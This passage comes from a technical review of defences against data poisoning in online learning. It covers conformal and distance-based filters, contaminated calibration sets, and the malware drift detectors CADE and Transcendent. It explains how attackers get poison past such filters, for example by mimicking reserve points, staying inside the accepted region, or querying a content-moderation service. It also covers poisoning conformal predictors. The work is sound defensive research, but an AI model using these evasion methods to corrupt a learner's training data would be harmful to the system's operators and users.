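Limiting the expected share of mistakes in each batch would not by itself keep the list clean. A rule that adds one ordinary point in every tenth batch and nothing otherwise has an expected share of only 10%, because nine batches in ten contain no mistakes, yet every point on its list is a mistake. WARDEN avoids this because it adds an ordinary point only if its p-value is below about 0.006, and the list does not affect that p-value. Balachandran proves that the expected number of wrong additions is at most 0.62 per batch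 of 64, for at least 95% of possible reserves. If real outliers enter the list at a steady rate, the share of mistakes on the list also stays bounded.

In the main experiments, the impurity never exceeded 0.111. In a later run with new random seeds, it exceeded that value in six of 3,840 cases, all with fewer than ten points on the list.

Balachandran claims that this holds even against an adaptive attacker who sees the reserve, the code and the full history and can insert any points. The proof requires only that the ordinary points remain exchangeable with the reserve. The claim is plausible because a wrong addition is by definition an ordinary point, which the attacker doesn't control.

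An appendix tests the claim by moving each outlier part of the way towards its nearest neighbour in the reserve. At a strength of 0.5, for instance, the outlier moves halfway to that neighbour.

| Strength of the mimicry | Highest impurity of the list | Outliers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 61.5% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.1% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.4% |

The list stayed clean because the disguised outliers never entered it. The guarantee held, but detection almost completely failed.

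The points that a filter fails to detect are the ones that can harm the learner. A filter that accepted every sample WARDEN failed to flag would have accepted about 96% of the outliers at a strength of 0.5. The test doesn't measure how much training on them would harm the learner, and moving a sample towards ordinary data may also make it less harmful. But WARDEN's proof doesn't carry over to a learning filter, because it only bounds how often ordinary points end up on the list of outliers. A learning filter would need a bound on how often it accepts poisoned points, and an attacker can choose how ordinary those points look.

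Freezing the comparison set still helps such a filter, because earlier admissions can't make the next one easier. In the urn model, b falls to zero, but a can remain high because it depends on how many poisoned samples pass without that help. In the earlier example where every poisoned sample passed, they made up 10.5% of the accepted samples. A frozen filter can keep that share from growing if the attacker doesn't send more poisoned samples, but it can't reduce it.

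### Poisoned calibration data

A frozen calibration set may contain poisoned photos from the start, and others may get in when the operator refreshes it. For example, the operator might refresh it with a random sample of everything users send, including photos the filter refused, because calibrating only on accepted photos steadily tightens the filter. Poisoned photos with very high scores can then enter the set.

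Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, calculated the effect. With n₀ honest and n₁ unwanted calibration examples, the false-rejection rate is at most

α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

where F is the average share of the unwanted examples that score at or below the threshold.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration photos are poisoned and score higher than all the others, so F = 0. At α = 0.05 the threshold is the 50th-highest score, which is only the 20th-highest honest one. The filter then refuses about 2.1% of honest photos instead of 5%, but it also accepts more poisoned ones. If the attacker controls a share α of the calibration set, here 50 such photos, the threshold is itself a poisoned score and the filter refuses almost nothing.

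If the unwanted examples all have low scores, F = 1 and the bound rises above α. This is the attack with 1,000 ordinary mugs, for which the formula also gives 55%. Tightening the filter takes many more photos than loosening it. At α = 0.05, it takes 20 low-scoring photos to move the threshold down by one honest photo, while a single very strange photo can move it up by nearly as much.

Bashari and colleagues tested contaminated calibration sets on six image datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. At α = 0.01 and 5% contamination, the test wrongly flagged only 0.4% of familiar images. With a clean calibration set, the same model would have detected almost twice as many outliers. The experiments simulated accidental contamination, so they don't show what an attacker could achieve.

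Deleting the calibration examples that score as most unusual raises the false-flag rate, because some of them are honest. When Bashari and colleagues removed the top 5%, the rate rose to 3.6%, more than three times the target. When they instead had the 50 highest-scoring examples labelled and removed only the true outliers, the rate was 0.8%, and the test detected 79% more outliers than with the contaminated set.

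The operator of the household classifier could do the same by asking staff to check the strangest calibration photos. The method's approximate guarantee requires that they check at most α(n + 1) photos, so 50 checks at α = 0.05 require at least 999 calibration photos. The checks would catch photos that loosen the filter, but not ordinary-looking ones that tighten it.

An attacker can also poison the model that computes the scores, without touching the calibration set. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) made small changes to 2% of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training images, aiming to change the size of the prediction sets for chosen images while leaving the predicted labels correct. The attacker needed only similar data on which to train another model, not the victim's model or training data.

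With a simple probability score, the attack reduced the average size of the targeted prediction sets by 46%. The original sets contained about two labels, so most ended up with one. With three existing defences against poisoning, the sets still shrank by between 34% and 39%. A similar attack on another dataset enlarged the sets instead.

If a filter accepts any label in the prediction set, a smaller set would block some corrections for the chosen images, and a larger set would let wrong labels through. The operator might not notice either change. The share of prediction sets that contained the true label stayed about the same, because the calibration data were clean and the method recalibrated after the attack. The study trained its classifiers from scratch, so the size of the effect on an online learner is uncertain.

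### Frozen, delayed and partitioned updating

The operator can freeze the filter, update it in checked batches, or divide the data so that each sample affects only part of the filter.

Freezing the filter gives the clearest protection against feedback, because a wrongly accepted sample then changes the learner but not the standard for the next sample. The operator has to freeze the scoring model as well as the calibration set. If the live classifier produces the scores, poisoned updates can still make later samples look more ordinary, as they did under the confidence rule. But a frozen trusted set becomes outdated, and by Balachandran's impossibility result, an operator with only unlabelled photos can't always tell natural drift from an attack.

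Delayed updating lets the filter adapt in steps. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming data, for example for 24 hours, and applying it only when there is enough to estimate the false-rejection rate reliably. The accepted region stays fixed during the delay, so getting one sample accepted doesn't let the attacker send a more extreme one next. In the mug example, 17 photos sent within one batch must all be at 4 or below, and they raise the average to 3.31 instead of 4.05.

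On its own this only slows the attack, since the next batch can start from 3.31. The protection comes from testing the updated filter on trusted mugs before using it. Suppose trusted mugs follow a bell curve around 2, with 5% of them more than 2 units from that centre. A filter centred at 3.31 would reject about 25% of them, so the operator would discard the batch. But an alarm that triggers when the filter rejects more than 7% of trusted mugs would still allow the centre to move by about 0.4 units.

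The test needs trusted photos that never enter the update, because an attacker could otherwise influence the estimate. It also needs many of them, because with only 99 photos, a rise from 5% to 7% could easily be due to chance.

Partitioned updating uses majority votes to limit the influence of each sample. Scholten and Günnemann (2025) used this approach to develop certificates for prediction sets in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*. They train classifiers on separate parts of the training data, calibrate on separate parts of the calibration data, and combine the results.

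The same idea would work for a filter's calibration set. The operator could divide it into 11 subsets, let each one accept or refuse a sample, and follow the majority. A poisoned calibration photo can change only one vote, provided that the photo doesn't affect how the others are divided. If nine subsets accept a sample and two refuse it, the attacker has to change four votes to reverse the decision, so three poisoned photos aren't enough, whatever they look like.

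Eleven subsets need 209 photos per class, at the usual minimum of 19 photos each. The bound on false rejections also loosens. Each subset rejects an honest sample with probability at most 5%, so on average at most 0.55 of the 11 reject it. The chance that six or more reject it is therefore at most 0.55/6, or 9.2%.

A certificate against three poisoned photos also gives little protection if the attacker can keep adding more. The operator could assign each account to a single subset so that one user can change at most one vote, but an attacker with many accounts could still change a majority of the votes.

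| Updating | Effect of one false admission on later decisions | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | None, if the scoring model is frozen too | Send samples that already look ordinary | The trusted set goes stale |
| Delayed | None until the next update | Shift the filter by less than the alarm detects | A large held-out set of trusted photos |
| Partitioned | At most one vote | Poison enough subsets to change the majority | Many more trusted photos per class |

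None of these methods checks whether an accepted sample is poisoned. Partitioning, for example, guarantees that a few poisoned calibration photos can't change the decision on a new sample, but that decision may be wrong even without them.

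## How well the filters resist crafted samples

A frozen filter stops an attacker from shifting the accepted region, but the attacker can still send samples that lie inside it. Wang and colleagues analysed how much damage such samples can do to a two-class learner that uses online gradient descent with the logistic loss. Their attacker knows the filter and wants to change the learner's parameters to those of a chosen target model.

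### Which models an attacker can reach

In the earlier example with two features, a typical mug has a handle value of 1 and a brightness of 1, written (1, 1), and a typical bowl is at (−1, 1). The learner's weights are (2, 0), so it relies on the handle and ignores brightness. Suppose the attacker wants to reverse the classifier by moving the weights to (−2, 0).

Training on a photo x labelled "bowl" changes the weights exactly as training on −x labelled "mug" would. We can therefore flip every bowl through the origin, which moves the typical bowl to (1, −1), and treat all samples as mugs. The update becomes

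θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(1 − f_y)x

so each accepted sample pushes the weights in the direction of its own position on the flipped picture. To reverse the classifier, the attacker needs pushes to the left.

The norm rule accepts everything inside a circle around the origin, so it accepts pushes in every direction. The attacker can always choose a sample that moves the weights straight towards the target and closes at least a fixed share of the remaining gap. If each sample closes 10% of it, 22 samples close 90% of the original gap, 44 close 99% and 66 close 99.9%. In general, the attacker needs at most about

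C × log(λ/ε)

samples, where λ is the length of the target's weight vector, ε is the distance from the target that the attacker will tolerate, and C depends on the circle's radius R and the learning rate. A smaller circle only slows the attack. When R is small, C grows roughly in proportion to 1/R, so halving the radius about doubles the number of samples.

At the other extreme, no number of samples is enough if the whole accepted region, after flipping, fits inside a convex set that contains no point in the target's direction. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The learner's total movement is a sum of accepted samples, each multiplied by a positive number, so it always points towards some part of the convex set. For example, if every accepted sample pushes the handle weight to the right, no combination of them can push it to the left.

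The slab rule can do this. It measures distance from the class centre along the handle axis only, so in the flipped picture both classes have the same accepted region, a vertical strip centred on a handle value of 1. With τ = 1.5, the strip runs from 0.25 to 1.75 and every accepted sample pushes right. With τ = 3, the value that separated the three example photos earlier, the strip runs from −0.5 to 2.5. The filter then accepts a photo labelled "bowl" with a handle value of 0.4, which becomes −0.4 in the flipped picture and pushes left, and the attacker can reverse the classifier quickly. The filter begins to accept samples that push left when τ rises above 2, the value at which the edge of the strip reaches the origin.

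The centroid rule accepts samples inside a circle around each class centre. After flipping, the centres are at (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the radius is at most 1, neither circle reaches the left half of the picture, so reversal is impossible. If the radius is above 1.41, both circles contain the origin and the attack is quick.

With a radius of 1.2, the circles miss the origin but extend slightly to its left. The attacker can send a photo at (−0.2, 1) labelled "mug", then one at (0.2, 1) labelled "bowl". Their effects on the brightness weight roughly cancel, while both lower the handle weight. Fewer than 20 such pairs bring the handle weight from 2 to zero at a learning rate of 0.5, if no honest photos arrive in between. This is why the impossibility condition has to cover the convex set around the whole region, not just the region.

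The same reasoning applies when staff label the photos and the attacker chooses only the images. If a straight line through the origin separates the true classes, every correctly labelled sample falls on one side of that line after flipping, so the attacker can't push the learner towards the other side, however many photos it sends.

A filter's resistance to crafted samples depends on the size of the inputs it accepts as well as their direction. Wang and colleagues give an example with one feature, in which the attacker wants to raise a weight from 0.5 to 1 at a learning rate of 1. One sample with the value 1.63 is enough. If the filter accepts only samples at 10, the attacker needs at least eight, and if it accepts only samples at 20, at least 551. The model already gives these larger inputs the submitted label with a probability above 99%, so each one changes the weight only slightly. A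 norm bound removes these inputs and keeps the smaller ones that are more useful to the attacker.

### What the slab rule leaves open

The slab rule blocks only targets that require a push against the direction between the class centres, and other targets can be just as harmful. With τ = 1.5, the filter accepts a photo at (−0.25, 1) labelled "bowl", which looks like a slightly unusual bowl of normal brightness. Each copy raises the handle weight a little and lowers the brightness weight much more. After about 54 copies, with no honest photos in between, the weights are near (2.7, −2.7) and the learner classifies a typical mug as a bowl. Almost every photo has a brightness of about 1, so the lower brightness weight shifts almost all of them towards "bowl".

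In their semi-online experiments, Wang and colleagues gave the attacks a different target, the exact reversal of the model learned from clean data. One of the four attacks instead chose samples that maximised the model's loss on clean validation data. The tests used four datasets, and the poisoned samples came at the end of the stream.

| Dataset | Task | Features | Clean samples | Poisoned samples |
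|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | Two tumour classes | 9 | 400 | 80 |
| MNIST | Digits 1 and 7 | 784 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bags and sandals | 784 | 8,000 | 100 |
| IMDB | Positive and negative film reviews | 100 | 10,000 | 200 |

Wang and colleagues tested each rule at ten thresholds, which accepted from 10% to 100% of the clean samples. They measured how closely the final model's weights pointed in the target's direction.

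With loose thresholds, three of the four attacks usually came close to the target. The norm rule was the weakest defence and the slab rule the strongest. According to the theory's conditions, the slab rule still made reversal impossible when it accepted 70% to 80% of clean samples.

Some attacks failed at strict thresholds where the theory predicted success, because a smaller accepted region can require more poisoned samples than the test allowed. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 1, attackers succeeded at those thresholds too, so the slower rate had provided part of the protection. Attackers still failed where reversal was impossible in theory.

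### Poison that passes several filters

The slab rule did worse in a test outside online learning. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested it along with four other filters:

- the distance to the class centre
- the loss under a model trained on all the data, including the poison
- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour
- the distance from the main directions in which the data vary

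The slab, centre and loss filters use the label in their scores, while the other two use only the input. The learner was a linear support vector machine trained once on a complete dataset. The attacker could add 3% more samples and knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Each filter removed the strangest 5% of each class before training.

Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the error against every filter. On the Enron emails, their attacks raised the error from 3% to 24%, using about 124 poisoned emails for a training set of 4,137. On the IMDB reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that ignored the filters all failed.

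Requiring each sample to pass several of these tests would probably not have stopped the poison, because it had to get past every filter. But the attacks used two separate weaknesses, and only one of them applies to a frozen filter.

The first weakness is that these filters learned what was normal from data that already contained the poison. Poisoned samples placed close together become one another's nearest neighbours, so each looks normal. A filter that compares samples only with a frozen trusted set doesn't have this problem, because a cluster of poison remains far from that set. A filter that also stores the samples it accepts would have the problem again once it accepted a few poisoned ones.

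The second weakness is that some harmful samples lie inside the accepted region from the start. Small amounts of poison barely moved the class centres. Attacks designed against centre and slab filters fitted only to clean data still worked, so freezing those filters would probably have made little difference.

Koh and colleagues also proved that, for linear classifiers of this kind, if the accepted region for each class is fixed and convex, any model the attacker can produce with many different samples can also be produced with copies of just two, one from each class. The theorem allows fractional copies, so it is approximate in practice. An attacker who has to search for photos that pass the filter may therefore need to find only two. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

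Poisoned samples can have a low loss under the final model, so checking for high loss after training can miss them. Stronger regularisation, which limits how far the data can pull the parameters, is also an unreliable defence because it sometimes made the attack more harmful. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the model being less able to fit the small poisoned group without getting other samples wrong.

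The damage on Enron shows that some attacks can get past the slab rule, but not what 3% poison would do to an online classifier. Koh's learner fits all its data together, while an online learner may see each sample only once. Wang and colleagues tested one of Koh's attacks with its samples in many different orders and found it ineffective because it ignored the effect of order.

### What evading the filter costs the attacker

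Even when poison gets through, the filter may have forced the attacker to use weaker samples. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) measured this for LASSO, a linear method that sets the weights of less useful features to zero.

An earlier attack on LASSO used the most damaging input, regardless of whether it could be detected. Frederickson and colleagues generated two such inputs for each of three datasets (spam emails, credit applications and congressional votes) and mixed them with 40 legitimate examples. They scored the mixture with four outlier detectors that didn't use the labels. Three of the detectors ranked the attack inputs as the most unusual in every dataset.

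Frederickson and colleagues then penalized attack inputs for being too far from honest examples. After that, the attack inputs almost never received the highest outlier scores, and most scored much lower.

The drawback of this disguise was clearest in a small artificial dataset of 50 honest points and one attack point. The filter rejected any point whose distance to the nearest honest point exceeded a threshold, and the attacker used the same distance measure to keep the attack point within that threshold.

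| Filter | Lowest average accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 8.3 points |
| Threshold of 5 | 93.9% | 2.2 points |
| Threshold of 3 | 94.2% | 1.9 points |
| Threshold of 1 | 94.1% | 2.0 points |

Without an attack, the accuracy was 96.1%. Evading the filter reduced the attack's damage by about three-quarters. An attack that exceeded the filter's threshold did no damage, because the filter removed its only attack point.

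Frederickson and colleagues conclude that a strict threshold helps the defender in this case, but warn that it would also reject honest samples after drift. The accuracies give little support for a strict threshold, since a threshold of 1 worked no better than a threshold of 3. Using any of these filters did limit the damage from a single point.

An online attacker can send more than one sample, so four disguised samples that each do a quarter of the damage might together match one undisguised sample, although their effects may not simply add up. Frederickson and colleagues did not test this. They found the same trade-off on all three real datasets, with every detector they tried scoring more damaging inputs as more unusual.

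That relationship can fail when the learner uses a feature that the filter ignores. In the slab example, the copies at (−0.25, 1) harmed the learner only through their brightness, which does not affect the slab score.

### Making strange inputs look familiar

An attacker who wants to teach the model from an unrelated image can try to raise the model's confidence in that image. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) tested this against two detectors that judged only the input. The attacker knew the model, the detector and the training data.

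The detector ODIN adjusts the input and the softmax temperature to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A second detector trains the classifier to give all classes roughly equal probabilities on synthetic unfamiliar images. Both used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images.

Sehwag and colleagues took images from other sources and changed each pixel by at most 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so that the classifier would confidently assign them to a randomly chosen class. The table gives the share of these images that each detector failed to flag.

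| Source of the images | ODIN, change of 8 | ODIN, change of 16 | Trained detector, change of 8 | Trained detector, change of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Before the changes, ODIN had detected more than 78% of the images from each source. Its good result on noise depended on the network, since almost all the altered noise images passed with a different architecture.

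The trained detector looks more robust, but the attack may have missed images that would pass. The attack followed the model's gradients, and it never approached complete success even with no limit on how much it could change an image. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the gradients gave it too little information. A search that didn't rely on gradients might have done better.

These attacks were designed to fool a finished model, not to poison one that is still learning. Against a teaching filter, the attacker would submit the altered image with the label the model now assigns it, so a test of label probability would accept it too. Like the meaningless images discussed earlier, it would barely change a learner that uses cross-entropy but could shift stored class means.

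Attackers don't need access to the model's internals. Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a commercial content-moderation service, using only the probabilities it returned. They started with 30 harmless images and got the service to classify each one into each of its four objectionable categories. This took about 3,000 queries on average. The service was not running an out-of-distribution filter, but an operator who shows users a filter's exact scores would give attackers similar help.

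### Evading a drift detector as well as a classifier

The closest test of a conformal method comes from malware detection. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked classifiers paired with drift detectors. Malware changes over time, so a drift detector flags new files that differ from the training data for analysts to inspect and use in retraining.

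Yang and colleagues studied two detectors:

- **CADE** uses an autoencoder trained to place files of the same class close together and files of different classes far apart. It measures a file's distance from the average of each class and compares it with the typical distance for that class. A file looks drifted if it is unusually far from every class.
- **Transcendent** computes conformal p-values. It draws a boundary between malware and harmless files with a support vector machine, and treats files far inside their class's side of the boundary as typical. It then multiplies the p-value of the predicted class by one minus the highest p-value of any other class.

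Transcendent sends the 500 files with the lowest results in a batch, meaning the strangest ones, to an analyst rather than using a fixed significance level. Those 500 were 8% of the later Windows files in the study and 12% of the later Android files. An altered malware file succeeded if the classifier labelled it harmless and it was not among the 500 strangest.

The attacker knew 10% of the training data and trained substitute models on it, without access to the real classifier or detector. The attacker could increase a file's features but not decrease them, since removing part of a program might break it. In the Windows data, only 17 of 2,381 features were safe to change. In the Android data, the attacker could add any features, up to a fixed number. A single pattern of changes had to work on all the malware.

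One version of the attack was designed to make a substitute classifier label the malware as harmless, and another to move the malware towards the average harmless file in a substitute autoencoder. Both worked well against the classifier alone. In the version that used the substitute classifier, 77.7% of the Windows malware passed with the smallest change and all of it with the largest. For Android, the share rose from 72.1% with 50 added features to 98.9% with 500.

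With CADE added, however, larger changes could make the combined attack less successful, because they created combinations that the autoencoder had not been trained on and moved the files away from the average harmless file. The attack based on the substitute classifier suffered more because it was not designed to keep the files near that average.

The same large changes could also work against Transcendent. Suppose harmless files typically lie 4 units past the boundary, and an altered malware file lands 20 units past it. CADE would measure the file as far from the average harmless file, but Transcendent measures only how far it is past the boundary. Since the file is even farther past than harmless files are, it gets a high p-value and looks typical. Yang and colleagues found that large changes designed with the substitute classifier worked better against Transcendent than those designed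 with a substitute autoencoder, even when Transcendent used an autoencoder's features.

On the Windows data, the attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the malware classifier's own features. Those features had not been trained to keep malware and harmless files far apart, so the attacker could more easily move malware across the gap between them.

Ranking scores against calibration data did not correct a score that made extreme files look typical, which is strong evidence that the score matters more than the conformal calculation. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two detectors also combine their scores differently, but the same mechanism makes classifiers confident far from their training data.

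### When the drift detector learns from the poison

Yang and colleagues also tested a poisoning attack, in which the attacker added its pattern of changes to harmless files and got them into the training set with their correct "harmless" label. The retrained classifier could then learn to associate the pattern with harmless files, making it more likely to mistake malware with that pattern for harmless files.

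The operator retrained on the files that looked most drifted, so the poison had to look strange to enter the training set, while the later malware had to look ordinary to avoid inspection. A teaching filter instead refuses strange samples, so it would have blocked at least some of this poison.

Much of the attacks' success against the classifier alone did not require poisoning, although the results look severe. The table compares attacks designed with the substitute classifier. After the operator balanced the classes by repeating malware samples, the poisoned files made up a little under 3% of the Windows training set and a little under 5% of the Android one.

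| Data and limit on the change | Malware passing without poisoning | Malware passing after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, smallest | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, largest | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning clearly helped when the attacker could make only small changes, but it added little or nothing at the largest changes. In the Windows data, the attack at the largest change had a 100% success rate both with no poisoned files and with 100.

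When the operator also retrained the drift detector, more poison sometimes made the combined attack less successful. An autoencoder has to reconstruct its training files, so it needs to tell the poisoned files apart. Yang and colleagues argue that the space near the average harmless file is too small for this, so the autoencoder moves files with the attacker's pattern farther from that average. Malware carrying the pattern then looks more drifted.

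The measured distances support this explanation in some cases. With a small autoencoder on the Windows data, and an attack designed using a similar one, the altered malware's mean distance from the average harmless file rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poison files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance for the same attack fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. Operators can't rely on this effect as a defence, because an attacker can send fewer files.

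The poisoning test was also simpler than a real stream, since every file added during retraining came from the attacker. Legitimate new files might have weakened the association with the attacker's pattern or changed how the autoencoder arranged its features. But the attacker never optimised directly against Transcendent's p-values, so a better-informed attacker might have evaded it more often.

### Attacking the coverage of a conformal predictor

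An attacker can also make a conformal filter reject correct teaching samples. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) studied language models that classify network traffic. Its nonconformity score was one minus the probability of the label, which is the simplest score for a teaching filter. It measured coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true label.

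The attacker could change some features of its traffic, such as the number of packets sent. Calibrating on clean traffic no longer guaranteed coverage, because the altered traffic was not exchangeable with it. If the operator knows how the attacker chooses its changes and can imitate them, it can apply the same kind of random changes to the calibration traffic, which makes the usual coverage proof valid again.

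Calibrating on altered traffic fails if the attacker searches for the changes that do the most harm. When Li let an attacker query the model's score for the true label after each change, coverage fell by up to 19 percentage points despite this calibration.

In a teaching system, the result would be more false rejections. Suppose analysts correctly label samples of an attacker's traffic as malicious and submit them for training. If the attacker has changed the traffic so that "malicious" gets a low probability, the filter may reject these samples, and the learner keeps missing that kind of attack. Li did not test whether the filter also wrongly accepts poisoned samples.

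Li also proposed computing the score only from features that the attacker can't affect, directly or indirectly. For example, if the attacker controls the number of packets, the score must also ignore any average calculated from that number. Because the attack doesn't change the remaining features, it can't change any score or prediction set. The remaining features did not change in any of 180 attack attempts. When only the directly controlled features were removed, coverage still differed by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

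The protection reduced accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 points. It also requires features that the attacker can't influence. A network operator may have such features, but in the household classifier the sender controls the whole photo and its label, which may leave nothing useful to score.

### What applies to conformal filters

If its threshold stays fixed and it doesn't break ties at random, a conformal filter makes the same decisions as an ordinary filter with the same score and threshold. An attack that works on the ordinary filter therefore also works on the conformal one.

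Changing α moves the boundary of the accepted region but doesn't change how the score ranks samples by strangeness. Any sample that passes at α = 0.2 also passes at α = 0.05, because a lower α sets a looser threshold. With a separate calibration set for each class, this holds within each class, but a score that passes for one label may fail for another.

Several tests used thresholds close to common conformal ones. Sehwag and colleagues' detectors accepted 95% of familiar images, much like an input-only conformal test at α = 0.05. The filters that Koh and colleagues attacked removed 5% of each class, like a within-label test at the same level, although their cut-offs were based on data that included poison. A proper calibration set would prevent some of those attacks, but the filters would still accept harmful samples with ordinary scores.

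| Test | What the attacker knew | What the filter judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm rule, Wang and colleagues | The filter and the whole stream | Input | The attacker can always reach the target |
| Slab rule, Wang and colleagues | The filter and the whole stream | Input and label | Strict thresholds prevent reversal |
| Five filters, Koh and colleagues | The training procedure, clean data and test data | Input in two, input and label in three | Enron error rose from 3% to 24% |
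| Distance filter, Frederickson and colleagues | The filter's distance rule | Input | The attack lost about three-quarters of its effect |
| Two confidence detectors, Sehwag and colleagues | The model and detector | Input | They missed up to 99.8% and 47.5% of altered images |
| Confidence rule, Collinge and colleagues | The training data, but no attempt to pass the filter | Input and label | The rule stopped the attack on 6 and 9 |
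| WARDEN's mimicry test, Balachandran | The reserve of ordinary points | Input | Detection fell from 61.5% to 0.4% |
| Transcendent, Yang and colleagues | 10% of the training data | Input and predicted label | Large changes could make malware look typical |
| Conformal prediction sets, Li | The true label's score, through queries | Input and true label | Coverage fell by up to 19 points |

Only WARDEN, Transcendent and Li's method use conformal p-values or prediction sets. A conformal filter could decide whether to learn from a submitted input and label, but none of these studies tests such a filter against an attacker who knows it. The evidence is therefore indirect, and it is strongest where the score the filter would use has already failed with a similar threshold, as confidence scores have on altered images.

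The slab rule's resistance to reversal could also carry over, but only if α is large enough. In the two-feature example, the threshold has to stay below 2, so the filter must refuse any mug whose handle value is more than 1 unit from the average. If honest handle values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 4.6% of honest mugs lie that far away, so α = 0.05 is just enough. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the share is 21%, and α would have to be about that large. Wang and colleagues' figure of 70% to 80% of clean samples accepted corresponds to an α between 0.2 and 0.3. An operator who chose 0.05 by convention might therefore get none of the slab rule's protection.

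## The cost of refusing legitimate new examples

An operator may have to raise α from 0.05 to 0.2 or more to get the slab rule's protection. The filter then rejects more legitimate samples, and the harm depends on which ones.

If honest samples resemble the calibration set, the filter refuses at most a share α of them on average. If they have drifted, for example because users have bought new phones, it usually refuses more. It refuses legitimate new examples, such as the first photo of an air fryer, about as often as it catches equally unusual poison, because the score measures how unusual a photo is, not why someone sent it.

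### A worked example

In an invented example, users send 1,000 samples, of which 900 are familiar, 80 are honest photos of new objects, and 20 are poisoned and just as strange as the new objects. An input-only filter with α = 0.05 refuses 5% of the familiar samples and 90% of the strange ones. That is 45 familiar samples, 72 photos of new objects and 18 poisoned samples, so 117 of the 135 refused samples are honest.

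To see how these numbers change with α, suppose the scores of familiar and strange samples follow two bell curves of equal width. On average, the filter then refuses:

| α | Familiar | New | Poisoned | Honest samples refused per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 58 | 14.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 72 | 18 | 6.5 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 76 | 19 | 8.7 |
| 0.20 | 180 | 78.5 | 19.6 | 13.2 |

Raising α from 0.05 to 0.10 catches one more poisoned sample and refuses 49 more honest ones. Lowering it to 0.01 accepts 50 more honest samples but also 3.5 more poisoned ones.

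At every α, a fifth of the strange samples that pass are poisoned, the same share as before filtering. At α = 0.05, for example, eight new samples and two poisoned ones pass. The filter reduces the number of poisoned samples but not their share, so the average of a new class would be just as distorted as without it.

The filter also slows down honest teaching. If each air fryer photo independently has a 90% chance of being refused, users have to send 50 photos on average to get five accepted. But photos of the same air fryer probably look alike, so the filter may refuse them all.

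If the score is based on the label's probability, the 45 familiar samples refused could include most of the corrections that the model needs, even though 855 similar samples pass.

### New classes count as successes for a detector

Research on class-incremental learning, in which a model learns groups of classes one after another, often tests detectors on legitimate new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) tests the detector just before the model learns each group after the first, which gives N − 1 tests for N groups. Test images from the classes already learned count as familiar, and those from the next group count as out-of-distribution.

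The detector scores higher when it flags images of classes that the model is about to learn. This makes sense for a classifier that should decline to name an unknown object. In a filter for teaching samples, however, every such flag would be a false rejection, so a detector with a higher score would block more legitimate samples.

*OpenCIL* (2024) combined four class-incremental learners with 15 detection methods and found that the learners can be severely biased towards out-of-distribution samples and newly added classes. If new classes get better scores than old ones, a single threshold could refuse legitimate samples from the old classes more often. Calibrating each class separately would correct this, but the operator would have to recalibrate after each model update.

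### Why a stricter filter can raise the error

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of strictness on a learner that starts with all its weights at zero. The stream had 400 samples for the breast cancer data and 1,000 for each of the other three datasets. The attacker controlled a tenth of the positions, chosen at random. The learner predicted each honest sample's label before training on it, and its error rate was the share of these predictions that were wrong over the whole stream.

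Error was mostly lowest when the threshold kept 70% or 90% of the honest samples, compared with stricter settings that kept 30% or 50% and a setting that kept everything. A looser filter let the attacker move the model faster, while a stricter one removed too many of the samples the model needed to learn. Doubling the attacker's share to 20% produced a similar trend.

Suppose 900 samples are honest and the attacker's 100 samples all pass because the attacker knows the filter. If the filter keeps 90% of the honest samples, 11% of the accepted samples are poisoned. If it keeps only 30%, the poisoned share rises to 27%. The stricter filter also forces the attacker to use weaker samples, but the learner gets only a third as many honest updates. If each honest update is equally useful, the stricter filter has to reduce the average effect of a poisoned sample by more than two-thirds to be worthwhile.

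The slab rule did best because it slowed the poisoning while keeping most honest samples. Results also depended on how hard the data was to learn. Honest samples quickly repaired the damage on the breast cancer data, which was the easiest to learn. The film reviews were harder, and with weak filters the attack caused more errors than there were poisoned samples.

The corresponding values of α, 0.3 and 0.1, may not suit the household classifier. It has already learned from trusted photos, so it loses less when the filter refuses familiar ones. It also has to learn new classes, which the experiments did not include, and a strict filter makes that harder.

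### Refusals after drift

Balachandran measured how far the false rejection rate can exceed α when the calibration data are out of date. At α = 0.10, detectors calibrated on training data wrongly flagged 19.4% of familiar test inputs on average, while those calibrated on separate test data flagged 10.0%. With the outdated calibration data, the rate was 1.3 to 2.2 times the target, depending on the type of model.

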